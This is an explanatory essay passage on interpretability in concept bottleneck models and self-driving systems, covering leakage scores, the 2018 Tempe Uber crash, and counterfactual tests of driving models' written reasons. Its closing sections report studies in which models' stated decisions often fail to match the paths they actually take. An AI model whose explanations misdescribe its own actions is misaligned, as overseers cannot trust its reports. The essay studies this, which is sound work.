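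A low leakage score does not by itself show that the decision depends on the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, three of which scored between 0.05 and 0.11 on leakage into the decision. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a reviewer selecting for low leakage would have chosen the design whose concepts matter least.

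### The price of closing the leak

The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it to the second step. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "hard" models that do this. In the example with 100 films, rounding would lower accuracy from 100% to 70%. Independent training also discourages leakage, because the second step never learns to extract extra information from the exact score. On the birds with 112 concepts, accuracy was four points lower with independent training than with joint training.

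Espinosa Zarlenga would rather keep the extra information but confine it to a place of its own. In his hybrid, the concept scores and the unnamed numbers are separate, and training includes a penalty for wrong decisions made with every concept corrected:

training loss = usual loss + weight × loss when all concepts have their true values

The penalty trains the second step to use corrected concepts properly and to take from the unnamed numbers only the information the concepts don't provide. A large hybrid trained without the penalty hardly responded to corrections. When it was trained with the penalty, its accuracy rose as more concepts were corrected, and its concept scores stayed nearly as accurate as the strict model's.

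For each species, he also compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the hybrid and strict models shared 4.3 of the five, while two strict models trained from different random starts shared 4.5. He questions why only the strict model should be called interpretable.

One answer is that 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The hybrid predicts the named concepts about as accurately as the strict model, so most of its extra 26 points must come from unnamed information. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a strict model only partly explains its predictions. The strict model does leave out features that an expert would mention, but a reviewer who asks why it chose a species can find nearly the whole reason in the concept scores, which she can't do with the hybrid. A hospital that wanted the extra accuracy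 could at least rerun each case with the unnamed numbers set to their averages, and flag the advice if it changed.

### Separate stages in a car

Self-driving cars have traditionally used separate modules. Perception finds and names objects, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the wheel. An *end-to-end* system instead learns to produce a path or a steering command from sensor data. The idea goes back to ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a vehicle in 1989.

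*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) reviews the arguments for both designs in self-driving cars. Engineers can trace a modular car's mistake to a particular module, which is hard to do in an end-to-end network. But an early mistake, such as misreading a traffic light, can spoil every later stage. Perception modules also typically pass on only a labelled box around each object. If the planner receives only a box labelled "pedestrian", for example, it cannot take into account that the person is looking at a phone.

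It is hard to say how much this reduces driving ability. Kapse names the lack of standardised benchmarks as an obstacle to fair comparison, and one common test, *open-loop* evaluation, is a poor substitute. Researchers give a system recordings of a drive and compare its planned path with the path the human driver took. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which removing the perception input left these scores almost unchanged. The car's own speed and direction already predict most of its path over the next few seconds. The scores can therefore hardly show whether a system drives better when it perceives the road in separate stages.

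*Closed-loop* tests let the system drive in a simulator, where its actions affect what happens next. According to *DriveE2E* (2025), engineers often have to design the scenarios by hand, and the simulated traffic may behave unrealistically. It is plausible that separate modules drive worse, but the numerical evidence is much weaker than for the corresponding claim about identifying birds.

### The Tempe crash

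A fatal crash shows what can go wrong between two modules. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used data from Uber to reconstruct what the car's software had inferred about her. The table is based on NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

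| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
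| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, as hers did from "vehicle" to "other" or "bicycle". A single position doesn't show which way someone is moving, so the prediction stage usually treated her as stationary.

Keeping her earlier positions might not have been enough to predict her path. Even when a classification lasted long enough for the software to use them, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, because it assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane follow the traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and NTSB found that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the software changed its hypothesis about what she was, such as "vehicle", it discarded observations of her position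 that were still valid. While a hypothesis stayed the same, an assumption about how vehicles move outweighed those observations.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian would have taken harder braking than the software allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay in such emergencies to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the car didn't brake during that delay. It hit her at 39 miles per hour. Within the software's braking limits, the car could have stopped from 45 miles per hour in about 42 metres. It was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then could have prevented the collision.

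The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause of the crash. She had been distracted by her phone. The agency listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Investigators could find the discarded history only because the system worked in stages. A log from a purely end-to-end network would contain the camera images and the planned path, but no line reading "other, not moving". Investigators could rerun such a network with altered images, but they would first have to guess what to alter.

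The software also lost information at the boundary between these stages, but this loss was avoidable. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, without merging the stages. Uber claims that the revised system would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). Although that estimate is Uber's own, the log supports the change itself. A typed record would store the positions and the classification as separate entries, so that revising one doesn't alter the other.

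### Joint training with readable outputs

Many recent planners try to combine the two designs. Early end-to-end systems had no separate perception and prediction tasks, which made them hard to interpret and optimise, according to *SparseDrive* (2024). *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes UniAD, from 2023, as a turning point. UniAD detects objects, tracks them, maps the road and predicts movements, and it learns all these tasks together to improve the final plan. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that UniAD's modules pass one another *queries*, which are lists of numbers, instead of only boxes and names. A planner can thus receive details that no label covers, while people can still read the detected objects and their predicted paths.

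Joint training can make the readable perception output slightly less accurate. *DualAD* (2024) reports a small loss of perception accuracy when its design was trained end to end, and reports the same for UniAD. If the planner gets what it needs through the queries, less accurate bounding boxes may not harm the driving, but they are less reliable for anyone who uses them to understand the car's behaviour.

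Readable outputs may also have no influence on the decision. The planner PARA-Drive learns perception, prediction and planning side by side but runs only the planning part on the road, according to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025). Engineers can switch off its readable outputs without changing the path. Koh and colleagues had described the same arrangement for images, in which a network predicts concepts and the answer separately from one shared representation. Such a network misidentified 16.2% of the birds, fewer than any other model they tested, but correcting one of its concepts does not change its answer.

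Guo and colleagues at the carmaker Geely tested how much the planner SparseDrive depends on the objects it detects by removing the query for one object at a time and measuring how far the planned path moved. They compared the results with a simple physical rule that uses position, speed and type to determine which objects could affect the car. On average, removing an object that could affect the car moved the path 9.5 times as far as removing one that could not, so the planner relies mostly on relevant objects. But in individual frames, the most influential irrelevant object moved the path as much as a relevant one.

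Removing a query removes everything in it, so the test shows that the plan depends on the object but not whether it depends on the readable label. To test that, researchers would have to change only the label in the query, for example from "pedestrian" to "vehicle". The physical rule also takes its positions and speeds from the planner's perception, so it would miss a pedestrian in the road whom the planner had wrongly located on the pavement.

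### Written reasons in driving models

Some newer driving models write a sentence such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian" before they produce a path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sentence controls the path. They changed the decision in it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", or deleted the text, and measured how far the path moved on average, minus the movement caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. They then checked whether the unedited path ended on the side named in the unedited sentence. The table gives results for three models on one set of real driving events.

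| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's sentences usually match its path, but rewriting the decision changes the path less than deleting the text does. The sentences and the path probably match because both follow from the same scene and driving instruction. A reviewer who checked only whether they matched would wrongly conclude that the sentences determined the path.

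Alpamayo-1.5 responds most to a rewritten decision, but this moves its path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras does. When the decision is left unedited, the path ends on the side it states less than half the time. Part of that mismatch may come from the measure, since a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it started. Even so, the result gives little reason to trust the stated decision as a description of what the car will do.

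Manalu and colleagues also took the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, erased it from the images, and ran the model again. In every case they evaluated, the new sentence no longer mentioned the object, so the written reasons depend on the images. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre the new sentence described.

Written reasoning of this kind seems to take little away from driving ability because the driving depends little on it. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without it. Leaving out the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while leaving out data on the car's own movement and route lowered them sharply. A model given only those data, as text, matched or beat one that also had images and reasoning.

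How well a model explains a scene also doesn't predict how well it drives. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models questions such as whether a parked car was affecting their vehicle. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below chance. Across the models, accuracy on these questions was statistically unrelated to accuracy in predicting paths.
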